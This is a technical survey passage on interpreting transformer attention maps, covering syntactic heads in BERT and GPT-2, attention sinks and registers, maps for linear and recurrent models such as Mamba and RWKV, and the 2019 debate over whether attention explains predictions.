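Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a parser that needs no training and links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "she read the book", "the" depends on "book" and "book" depends on "read". They took the word with the largest weight in each row as the head's guess at the linked word, then compared these guesses with links that people had marked in newspaper sentences. They tried the links in both directions.

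A high score means little by itself, because many relations link words a fixed distance apart. For example, an article often comes just before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared the scores for each relation with a baseline that always guesses the word at the best fixed distance for that relation.

| Relation | Best BERT head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
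| Determiner ("the", "a") and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object and preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Particle and verb ("give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun and the noun it modifies ("oil price") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The attention head for particles has the highest score but beats its baseline by less than eight points, while the head for direct objects more than doubles its baseline. For nouns that modify other nouns, always choosing the next word works almost exactly as well as using the attention head. No single attention head does well at grammar as a whole.

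Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier to combine all the maps, aided by word vectors, and it found the right link for 77% of words. A classifier with only word vectors and distances got 58% right. The first classifier dropped to 30% when its maps came from a BERT with random weights above its word and position vectors, so it wasn't doing the parsing by itself. The trained model's maps contain a good deal of grammar, but this doesn't establish that its predictions depend on that grammar, and Clark and colleagues didn't claim so. They wanted to know what the model had learned, and counted an attention head that tracks grammar as a finding even if some predictions don't use it.

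An attention head can appear to follow grammar when it only follows position. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) calculated the share of each GPT-2 small head's attention weight that connects grammatically linked tokens. The highest share, 0.42, belonged to a head that attends to the previous token regardless of content. Adjacent tokens in their corpus had a 42% chance of being linked, so a rule that always picks the previous token would get the same score.

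They could recognise this head because they had also measured how much each head's weights depend on the text:

variability = Σ |αᵢⱼ − ᾱᵢⱼ| / (2 Σ αᵢⱼ)

Here ᾱᵢⱼ is the average weight that position i gives to position j over all sentences, and both sums run over all sentences and pairs of positions. A head whose weights don't depend on the text scores 0, and the previous-token head scored 0.004. In the same study, agreement with grammar was highest in layers 2 to 4, where attention also spanned the shortest distances, so distance may explain part of that result too.

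### The weight on the first token

Before calculating these scores, Vig and Belinkov discarded the weight on the first token of each sentence. That weight averaged 57% of the total and exceeded 97% in some heads. They called it null attention because heads seemed to focus on the first token by default when the rest of the sentence held nothing relevant.

In BERT, the separator token has a similar role. It received more than half of the attention weight in layers 6 to 10, compared with about one sixty-fourth under an even spread. Clark and colleagues guessed that the separator is a default target for attention. They also considered whether it collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read, but then heads should attend widely from the separator's own position, and over 90% of their weight there went to the separators themselves. The head that links direct objects to verbs also gave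 most of its weight to the separator when the attending word wasn't a noun. Both findings fit the guess that the separator is a default, as do the separators' short value vectors.

The term *attention sink* came from a practical failure. To save memory on long texts, a model can store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of the text get worse.

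| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first tokens with line breaks works almost as well as keeping the original words, so their content hardly matters. The model gathers almost nothing from these tokens but collapses without them, because softmax divides by a total over all tokens. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and that token's value is close to zero. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1, so the head adds very little. If we delete the first token, the other weights grow tenfold, and so does the head's output.

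Xiao and colleagues proposed that first tokens take this role because every later position can read them. They also trained small models with a dedicated extra token at the start of every text. Keeping only that token was enough for these models to make stable predictions, whereas an ordinary model needed several initial tokens.

Attention sinks also appear in large, recent models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the first token on a typical prompt. They also examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the first token the shortest, so the head changes a position's vector strongly when it attends to an apostrophe and barely at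 all when it attends to the first token.

Barbero and colleagues argue that such idling is useful because it stops a deep model from blending its positions. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the effect spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the first token. This fits their account, though removing a token that normally begins every text may disturb the model in other ways.

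### Why softmax needs a sink

These observations don't establish whether softmax models need sinks or training just happens to produce them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model needs them for at least one simple task.

The task imitates heads like the one for apostrophes. Each sequence starts with a fixed token, followed by tokens with random content, one of which also has a trigger mark. At the trigger, the layer must output the average of all tokens from the second up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero.

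The single-layer theorem establishes that, for any small ε and δ, there is an error level below which every softmax solution, with probability at least 1 − δ, gives the first token a weight of at least 1 − ε at every non-trigger position.

To output zero at a non-trigger position, a softmax layer has to put its weight on a token whose value is zero and which isn't needed for the average at the trigger. The output is a weighted average of values, and the weights can't all be zero because they sum to one. Nonzero values don't reliably cancel when the content is random, and if all the ordinary tokens had values of zero, the layer would have nothing to average at the trigger.

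To prove this, suppose that a nearly perfect layer regularly leaves a fixed share of its weight on ordinary tokens. The first position can read only itself and must output zero, so the first token's value v₁ is close to zero. If the second token isn't the trigger, its contribution at its own position must also be close to zero, because the only other contribution there comes from v₁. Adding tokens to a softmax row can only lower the existing weights, so the argument extends to longer sequences one token at a time. Each contribution is a weight times a value, so if the weight isn't small, the value must be. The layer therefore has to shrink the values of many ordinary tokens almost to zero.

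Among those tokens there are two, z and z′, that differ clearly in a single entry of their content. Place each of them between the first token and the same trigger t. The correct outputs are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, which differ by (z − z′)/2. What the layer produces for z is

α₁v₁ + α₂v(z) + α₃v(t)

and the first two terms almost vanish. The same holds for z′, so both outputs are nearly multiples of the one vector v(t). They can differ only along its direction, and because the content has at least two entries, the proof can choose z and z′ so that their difference points elsewhere. The layer therefore gets at least one of the two sequences wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it was nearly perfect.

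ReLU attention doesn't need to put weight on the first token, because its weights can all be zero. In Ran-Milo's construction, which solves the task exactly, the weight at position i is the ReLU of the score divided by i − 1. The query responds only to the trigger mark, and the keys respond to every token except the first. If the trigger is at position 4, its row is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, and every other row contains only zeros.

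None of the scores in this construction is negative, so the ReLU never changes them. Plain linear attention with the same matrices and the same division by i − 1 would therefore also solve the task without a sink. Linear attention that divides positive weights by their sum would still need a sink, so dropping the exponential alone is not enough. Ran-Milo notes that the proof covers any attention whose rows sum to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding a token never raises the existing weights, and this kind of linear attention meets both conditions.

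The trained models behaved as the theorems predict. Across 1,000 test sequences, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position, while a ReLU model reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on that token. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer forms a sink at some non-trigger position. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, one head gave the first token almost no weight while others had clear sinks.

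The proof concerns an artificial task and layers without feed-forward networks, so it can't show that normalisation causes the sinks in real language models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) provides better evidence that it does. The paper reports that no sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters when sigmoid attention without normalisation replaced softmax.

A dark column under the first token can thus mean, as it does under BERT's separators, that a head is gathering almost nothing.

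### Bright patches in image models

Vision transformers produce a similar pattern. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports isolated bright patches in the attention maps of several image models, often in plain background such as an empty wall or sky. Someone who took the map as an explanation might conclude that the model had based its answer on the background.

In the largest DINOv2 model, these patches made up about 2% of the total, and their output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. The long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors to test what they contained. The classifiers recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from ordinary vectors, compared with 22.8% from long ones. But they identified the aircraft in a photograph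 only 17.1% of the time from ordinary vectors, compared with 79.1% from long ones. The model had apparently overwritten redundant background patches with information about the whole image.

Their remedy was to add a few learned tokens, called *registers*, that correspond to no part of the image. When they retrained three kinds of model with registers, the long patch vectors disappeared and the maps became smooth. On one benchmark, the score of a method that finds objects from such features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed several of the original claims and found that others don't hold for every model. Retraining may be unnecessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang and Dravid, 2025) traced the long vectors to a small set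 of neurons and cleaned up the maps of already trained models by redirecting those neurons' activations into an extra, untrained token.

The old computation may continue even when a map of this kind looks clean, because registers don't correspond to any part of the image and a heat map over the image leaves out the weight they receive. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that registers in DINOv2 absorb most of the weight that used to go to sinks elsewhere, and concluded that registers relocate sinks rather than eliminate them.

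Fesser and colleagues also found that sinks with the same dark stripe can do quite different things. In some heads the sink's value is close to zero and the head does nothing, as in the trigger task. In others the value has an ordinary length, and the head *broadcasts* it, adding nearly the same vector to every position. The map alone can't separate these cases, but the value vector can. If a sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, the head's output is no longer than δ and no value is longer than V, then the sink's own value is no longer than

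(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If a head puts a weight of 0.95 on one token, its output is no longer than 0.1, and no value vector is longer than 2, then that token's value vector can be at most about 0.21 long. A head that concentrates this strongly on one token can produce a small output only if that token's value vector is short.

In the largest DINOv2 model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in the deeper layers tended to broadcast. Swapping the values confirmed that the two groups work differently. Surprisingly, replacing a sink's value in the broadcasting heads with one from another image changed little, so what these heads broadcast is largely the same for every image. This need not contradict Darcet and colleagues, because a patch vector can hold information about the whole image without these particular heads passing it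 on.

Design changes also affect the two kinds of sink differently. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with a gate that lets a head switch off its output, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

Researchers disagree in a similar way about the sink in language models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that some interpret it as a null position and others as a staging area for information that later layers collect. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work reporting that, in models that handle both images and text, the sink holds global information that shapes the output. An explicit outlet for attention does not always replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token still drew substantial weight in several heads after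 each head was given a learned sink score that competes in the softmax.

Softmax can't fully explain the image artefacts either. *Mamba-R* (2024) describes similar artefacts in Vision Mamba, which has no softmax attention, and reports that registers reduced them too.

### The same attention in failures and successes

A language model told not to use a word will often use it anyway. One possible explanation is that naming the word draws the model's attention to it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each called for a single obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and telling it not to use that word. The model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word in 624 cases.

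The position that produces the answer gave more weight to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of the failures and 92.6% of the successes, so the maps don't support attention as an explanation for the failures. The first version of the study had not measured how common its proposed signs of failure were among successes, and the corrected version drops attention as an explanation.

The table covers prompts for which the model would have output the forbidden word with a probability of at least 0.8 without the prohibition. The weights are averages over heads and layers.

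| | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Weight on "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Weight on the question | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Drop in the forbidden word's probability due to the instruction | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Push on the forbidden word's final score from the last attention step | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Push from the last feed-forward network | +12.4 | +9.7 |

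The instruction worked far better in the successes than in the failures, partly because failure was defined by the model's answer. The attention weights were nearly identical in both, yet the last attention step suppressed the forbidden word about 50% more strongly in the successes. This is possible because similar weights can multiply different values. The larger difference was in the feed-forward network, which has no attention map.

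Averaging over all heads could hide a few that behave differently. The weights also show only what one position attends to, and the instruction may already have changed the vectors at other positions. Rana's result therefore shows that these averages can't be used to tell a failure from a success, but attention may still play a role.

### Finding idle and positional heads

Observation is enough to support claims about a head's weights. If a head's variability stays near zero over a large and varied set of texts, its weights depend on position, not content, at least for texts of that kind. Clark and colleagues found four BERT heads that give over half their weight to the previous token and five that favour the next one, and these heads are natural candidates for this check.

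Idle heads are a little harder to identify. Barbero and colleagues count the heads whose average attention weight on the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. The length of the first token's value vector then shows which of these candidates add almost nothing. The result also depends on the text used. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that acts as a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on GitHub code, so a survey of encyclopedia articles alone would wrongly suggest that the head is always idle.

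For heads that respond to content, maps are a good source of hypotheses. Vig and Belinkov ranked sentences by the largest single weight that each GPT-2 head produced. For one head in the last layer, the top sentences had commas attending to the place name before them, as in "Marietta, Georgia", and the researchers suggested that this helps the model predict the next name. But ranking by the largest weight selects a head's most striking cases, and most heads in the study responded to several kinds of pattern. Testing the idea about place names would require checking what the head does at other commas and whether removing the head makes the model worse at predicting "Georgia".

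## Maps recovered from trained models without softmax

Surveys of softmax heads start from weights that the layer itself computes. For a layer without softmax, researchers must decide what to plot, often reconstruct it, and then choose a scale, so the published maps partly reflect these choices.

### Template maps over whole images

The layer designed by Shen and colleagues multiplies its values by its template maps, so the maps don't need to be reconstructed. A module has 64 templates by default, and the paper's figure shows the maps of three for each of four photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. One tends to cover the foreground, another the core parts of objects, and the third their outer parts. The maps come from the finest level of the researchers' object detector, where the input has 224 × 320 = 71,680 positions.

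These three maps are easy to recognise, but they provide little evidence about the other 61. They also don't show what any position gathers, because that depends on the position's query. One patch may take 90% of its mixture from the foreground template and another patch only 2%, and the plot would look the same. No one could compare the maps with softmax maps from the same place in the network, because a softmax module there would have needed 20.8 GB of memory, more than was available.

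Shen and colleagues take the distinct templates as evidence that attention maps in general are mixtures of a few templates. Their own module builds its maps this way by design, so its templates don't establish that softmax attention maps have the same structure. The detector scores about the same with 32, 64 and 128 templates (40.4, 40.6 and 40.3), which shows only that this detector doesn't benefit from having more than 32.

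### Heat maps around one patch

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax-free Linear Transformers*, plotted single rows instead. They marked one patch of an image with a cross and coloured every patch by the weight that the marked patch gave it, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They compared their own model, SOFT, with an ordinary transformer and two efficient approximations of softmax attention, Performer and Nyströmformer. They judged that SOFT captured both nearby and distant relations. In a photograph of two birds, one head focused on the black bird while another covered both.

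SOFT drops the division by the row total but keeps an exponential:

αᵢⱼ = exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / 2√d)

Multiplying out the square gives exp(qᵢ · kⱼ/√d) times one factor that depends on the query's length and one that depends on the key's. The query's factor is the same along the whole row, so scaling the row to 0–1 removes it. If all the keys have the same length, scaling removes the key's factor too, and the scaled row is identical to a scaled softmax row. Any similarity between the two maps is therefore weak evidence about linear attention that uses plain scores.

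SOFT also uses the same vectors as queries and keys. Under its formula, a patch always matches itself best, so some of the brightness around the cross comes from the formula itself. The weight between two patches is also the same in both directions.

SOFT avoids computing the full grid by comparing every token with 49 sampled tokens and rebuilding the map from those comparisons. The rebuilt weights can be negative. For example, if each token's vector is a single number and the sampled tokens are at 0 and 1, the normalised version of the method gives tokens at −1 and 2 a mutual weight of −0.07. Rescaling the map to 0–1 hides the sign of the most negative cell by making it the palest.

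The scale also hides the overall size of the weights, which can greatly affect accuracy. The first version of SOFT classified 82.5% of images correctly at its training size of 3,136 tokens. On larger versions of the images, accuracy fell to 33.7% at 9,216 tokens and 0.14% at 16,384. Lu and colleagues traced this drop to the attention matrix, whose largest eigenvalue could grow with the number of tokens, whereas softmax keeps it at or below 1. A normalised version still reached 80.2% at 16,384 tokens.

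### Hidden attention in Mamba, RWKV and Griffin

Ali and colleagues plotted the maps they had derived for Mamba by unrolling its recurrence. Wolf and colleagues plotted maps from their fuller formula, which includes the gate, convolution and normalisation. They extended it to RWKV, another recurrent language model, and to Griffin, the design behind Recurrent Gemma. Both groups showed maps from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model.

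| Study | Models without softmax | Compared with | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, images | Vision Mamba (tiny) | DeiT-Tiny | First 64 tokens of ImageNet test images |
| Ali and colleagues, text | Mamba (130M) | Pythia (160M) | First 64 tokens of passages from the Lambada dataset |
| Wolf and colleagues | Mamba (2.8B), RWKV (430M), Recurrent Gemma (2B) | A transformer | A 32-token prompt |

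Ali and colleagues found the Mamba and transformer maps similar. In both, links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. The image maps also shared bands parallel to the diagonal, offset from it by the width of the patch grid. In a grid 14 patches wide, the patch directly above another comes 14 positions earlier, so such a band means that the model draws on each patch's vertical neighbours. Wolf and colleagues also found similar maps in the larger models, though RWKV's had distinct horizontal tiles and Mamba's looked more continuous.

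Both groups judged the likeness by eye, and some of it is weak evidence. Any model that processes its input from left to right has an empty upper triangle, and any layer whose memory fades tends to have a bright diagonal. The bands in the image maps are better evidence, because neither property would produce them.

The formulas for RWKV and Griffin also contain a difference that is hard to see in the plots. In a transformer, each row has its own query, so two positions can pick out different words. In RWKV, as Wolf and colleagues write it, an earlier token's weight depends on its key, its distance and the row total, and a gate then scales the whole row. For two earlier tokens j and m, the ratio of their weights in one channel is

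αᵢⱼ / αᵢₘ = exp(kⱼ − kₘ + (j − m)w)

where w is a fixed decay rate. The reading position i has dropped out, so every later position draws on the two tokens in the same proportion. The same is true of Griffin's recurrence, apart from the few latest tokens that its convolution mixes. Positions can still differ in how much they take from each channel, because the gate controls that. But a row in one of these maps can't show what that particular position was looking for. Mamba's can, at least in part, because its C acts as a query.

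Wolf and colleagues also left parts of the Vision Mamba layer out of the formula to see how the maps changed. They combined each version with gradients for the predicted class and measured how well the result overlapped with outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs:

| Parts of the layer in the map | Overlap with object outlines |
|---|---|
| All | 62.5% |
| All but the activation | 62.4% |
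| All but the gate | 55.8% |
| Recurrence only | 53.2% |
| All but the convolution | 50.6% |

The map without the convolution scores lower than the bare recurrence, so adding more of the layer to the map doesn't always raise the score. But overlap with outlines measures how plausible a map looks. The reason to include the gate and convolution is that the layer applies them, whatever their effect on overlap.

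### Absolute values and min–max scaling

Both groups applied softmax to each row for the transformers. For the other models, they took absolute values and applied min–max scaling, which subtracts the smallest number in the map and divides by the range. The three-token example shows the effect on plain linear attention, assuming 2 is the largest weight in the map and the blocked cells count as 0.

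| Last row of the map | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear weights | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| The same head, 1,000 times weaker | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| Either one after scaling | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Softmax weights | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

After scaling, the third token has the same colour as the first, although the layer adds one value and subtracts the other. Scaling also makes a head that does almost nothing look as active as a strong one. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this second effect. They explain that certain columns in some Mamba maps, where the diagonal seemed to be missing and the attention looked diffuse, have little activity in practice.

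Min–max scaling does not change a left-to-right softmax map, because its values already run from 0 in the blocked cells to 1 in the top-left corner. Scaling the transformer maps too would therefore not make the comparison fair, since only the other models' maps lose the sign and size of their weights. A scale centred on zero would restore the signs, but comparing sizes would still require the contributions.

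To make heat maps for whole images, Ali and colleagues also averaged the weights over channels, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. The tiny Vision Mamba has 384 channels. If their weights were equal in size and random in sign, the average would typically be about a twentieth the size of each weight.

Averaging over the channels of a Mamba layer can cancel the weights on earlier tokens, but not the weight a position gives itself. All channels in a layer share B and C and differ only in their decay rates and in a positive step size, Δ. A position's weight on itself is Δ(C · B), which has the same sign in every channel. The weight on an earlier token also depends on the decay rates, so its sign can differ between channels. Suppose C is (1, 1) and an earlier token's B is (1, −0.5). A channel in which the two entries have decayed to 0.9 and 0.1 of their size gives that token a weight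 of 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, before multiplying by Δ. A channel with the opposite decay gives it 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35. The average can therefore make a Mamba layer look more local than its channels are. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent the cancellation but would also count subtracted values as added ones.

In one of the few results that Ali and colleagues averaged over a whole test set, the patches nearest to Vision Mamba's summary token had the most influence on it. Decay alone would produce this pattern, and cancellation between channels could exaggerate it.

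### Sharpness and reach

Entropy puts a number on how evenly a row spreads its weight:

entropy = −Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ

In the three-token example, the softmax row has an entropy of 0.71. The row from linear attention with the positive feature map has an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally weighted tokens, which is 2.0 for softmax and almost 3 for linear attention.

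The linear weights are flatter, and they can also rank keys differently from the dot product. For the query (1, 2), the key (3, −3) has a score of −3 and the key (0, 1) has a score of 2, but the same feature map gives them similarities of 8.15 and 8. Softmax would give the second key about 148 times the weight of the first. A dark cell in a linear map may therefore mark a token whose dot product with the query is low.

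Flat weights matter more as the text gets longer. For one token to get half of a row's weight when the other n − 1 tokens all have the same similarity to the query, its similarity must be n − 1 times theirs. With softmax, this takes a score advantage of ln(n − 1), or 11.1 for 64,000 tokens. Positive linear attention needs one dot product of features to be 63,999 times another. With the ratio of 1.6 in the example, the favoured token would get at most 0.0025% of the weight. Softmax weights are also flat if the scores stay close together, but a query vector with a larger norm can sharpen a softmax row.

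Entropy requires weights that are positive and sum to one, so it does not apply directly to Mamba or Gated DeltaNet. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) instead compared newer models by the average distance over which each head attends. It found that in most layers of softmax-only models, the majority of heads attend to distant context. The softmax layers in Qwen3-Next behave the same way, but its DeltaNet layers attend over shorter distances. The DeltaNet layers also overlap strongly with each other, even when they are far apart in the model, and very little with the softmax layers.

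The paper concludes that linear attention makes less use of long contexts in agent tasks. Decay should have this effect, but signed weights have no natural average distance, so the size of the gap depends on the convention used to turn them into shares. A short average distance in one layer also doesn't limit the reach of the whole model, because information can travel further over several layers.

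In *SoLA-Vision*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) plotted how strongly a layer's features responded across a photograph of five owls, to examine the layer's reach without reconstructing any attention weights. With 196 patches, a linear layer responded to all five owls. With 4,096 patches, some of the linear layer's responses weakened or vanished, while a softmax layer still responded to all five.

Their explanation is again decay. If a token's weight fades as exp(−wΔ) with distance Δ, it falls to a fraction ε at

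Δ = ln(1/ε) / w

With w = 0.01, for instance, 1% of the weight is left after about 460 positions. Li and colleagues calculate that this range grows only with the square root of the number of layers, so 16 layers reach about four times as far as one. Their calculation assumes a fixed decay rate, but Mamba and Gated DeltaNet compute the rate from the input.

The owls are only one example, and activation maps show where features are strong, not where the information came from. A short range also doesn't always reduce accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a model with six linear layers classified 83.3% of images correctly, compared with 81.5% for six softmax layers. Replacing the fourth linear layer with a softmax layer gave 84.0%.

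### Sinks without softmax

Ran-Milo notes, citing other researchers, that attention sinks do not appear in Mamba-based models or in gated attention. Their absence is easier to explain in Mamba, because its weights have no fixed total and a channel can give every token a weight near zero.

Gated attention keeps the softmax. It multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, which can reduce the output to almost nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such gates eliminated sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a gate for each head cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the softmax layers of Qwen3.5 use this kind of gate.

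The gate removes the sink even though each row of the layer's attention map still sums to one, so the constraint alone doesn't produce a sink in a trained model. The head must also have no other way to do nothing, as in the layers that Ran-Milo's proof covers. Without the sink, which shows up as a dark stripe under the first token, readers lose a useful sign that a head is idle. In Qwen3.5, a head may spread its weight over sensible-looking words while its gate is almost shut, so the map is misleading without the gate's value.

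*Softpick* (2025) compares several remedies for attention sinks by how often heads still form one. Compared with softmax, a gate lowered the rate by about 90% or more, and a version of softmax with ReLU lowered it by more than 80%. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets a row sum to less than one, only halved it. The paper's own method, a rectified softmax, can give every token a weight of exactly zero. On one text, a head in the softmax model attended almost entirely to the first token, while the corresponding map in the rectified model was blank.

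In hybrids, the evidence about the linear layers is indirect and comes from *massive activations*, a few entries in a token's vector that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and usually occur at sink tokens. In a pure softmax transformer, these activations persist through most of the layers. Su and colleagues tracked them in hybrids with one softmax layer in every 12, across five kinds of linear layer and two model sizes. In at least 99.4% of cases, the activation within each block of linear layers peaked immediately before the next softmax layer.

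They then trained small Gated DeltaNet models with a single softmax layer in an early, middle or late position, and the peak moved with that layer. In another model, they tracked one vector entry across layers. Layer 11 wrote the large number into that entry. Layer 12 used the token carrying it as a sink for its softmax attention, then cancelled most of the number. The model seems to create the sink for the softmax layer and remove it afterwards, which suggests that the linear layers have little need for it.

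This is less clear when softmax layers are more frequent. In Gated DeltaNet models with 1.3 billion parameters, the linear layers between two peaks retained on average 18% of the activation when one layer in 12 used softmax, and 78% when one in three did. At the higher frequency, the large entries pass through most of the linear layers and might serve some purpose there.

Su and colleagues found the same arrangement in 12 public models, including versions of Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5. This doesn't contradict the finding that gates remove sinks, because they defined the sink for each input as the token with the highest average weight in the softmax layers. Every input has such a token, however small its weight. Massive activations don't prove that there is a sink either. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that a gate on the value vectors removed the massive activations but not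 the sinks.

Effective maps of the linear layers would be more direct evidence, but no one appears to have published any for Kimi Linear. Identifying sinks in them would also require a new definition of a sink. The usual test is whether the first token's average weight exceeds 0.3, which works only if each row sums to one. Otherwise, a weight of 0.3 may be most of what a head gathers or a negligible part of it.

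## Experiments that change the attention weights

An attention map describes one run of a model, whether the layer computed the map or a researcher reconstructed it afterwards. To learn whether the model's answer depended on the attention weights, researchers have to change those weights and rerun the rest of the model. Several groups did this in 2019 and started a dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Their first experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers.

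### One row of weights over a recurrent network

In the usual set-up, a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, produces a vector for each word, called its *hidden state*. The attention layer gives each hidden state a softmax weight and adds up the weighted states, and a small classifier turns the sum into a prediction. The model has one row of weights per text, whereas BERT-base has 144 full maps. Each hidden state may contain information from the whole text before the attention layer weights it.

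Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

To check the first property, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by two other measures. One was the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes with the word's input while the weights stay fixed. The other was the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They also tried a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so its hidden states don't mix words. Where the table gives a range, it covers the two classes of text.

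| Task | Weights and gradients, LSTM | Weights and gradients, simple encoder | Weights and deletion, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two measures rank a little over two thirds of all word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The deletion test is the most direct test of whether attention explains the output, because it removes the word itself. Most words in a long text hardly affect the output, and their arbitrary order could lower any such correlation. But gradients and deletion correlated with each other more strongly than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, so this noise can't explain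 the whole gap.

The same kind of attention layer did much better on top of the simple encoder, so the LSTM causes much of the problem. It spreads information about each word over many hidden states, which means a weight on a hidden state is no longer a weight on a word.

### Shuffled weights and an adversarial search

For the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one negative film review, the word "waste" stood out in the map, yet shuffling the weights changed the model's output, a number between 0 and 1, by a median of only 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts in which one word had a very large weight. In the diabetes notes, however, shuffling often changed the prediction considerably when the model had identified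 the patient as diabetic, probably because a few words are almost enough to make the diagnosis.

Next they searched for weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own but leave the prediction almost unchanged. For k alternative sets of weights α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, the search maximises

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) × Σ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

on the condition that

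TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε

Here α is the model's own row of weights and ŷ is its prediction. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original, and the second pushes them away from each other. With ε set to 0.01 for text classification, the search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output remained 0.01.

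The search's success is unsurprising. An average IMDB review in this dataset has 179 words and therefore 179 weights. The alternative weights must sum to one and keep the classifier's single output score the same. These two equations leave 177 independent directions in which the weights can shift, far more than the null space of a transformer head would allow for a text of this length.

Both tests show that the prediction often did not depend on this particular row of weights. They don't affect the aggregation claim, since the layer did mix the hidden states in the proportions that the map shows. They also don't remove any words, because the hidden states stay the same. Jain and Wallace went further and argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same output. This is plausible for "was", but a review may contain five damning words, any one of which would be enough to produce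 the same prediction.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but raised two objections to the changed weights. The first was that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with everything else, whereas the search chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. Bhardwaj and colleagues later made a similar objection to the proof that attention weights are non-identifiable. The second was that attention might provide one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make the first one false.

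They then proposed their own tests, first checking whether the tasks require attention at all. They trained the same LSTM with every attention weight fixed at 1/n, where n is the number of words. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01. If a model does just as well without learned attention weights, changing those weights is weak evidence about attention in general, so they dropped both datasets. One was 20 Newsgroups, which had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations.

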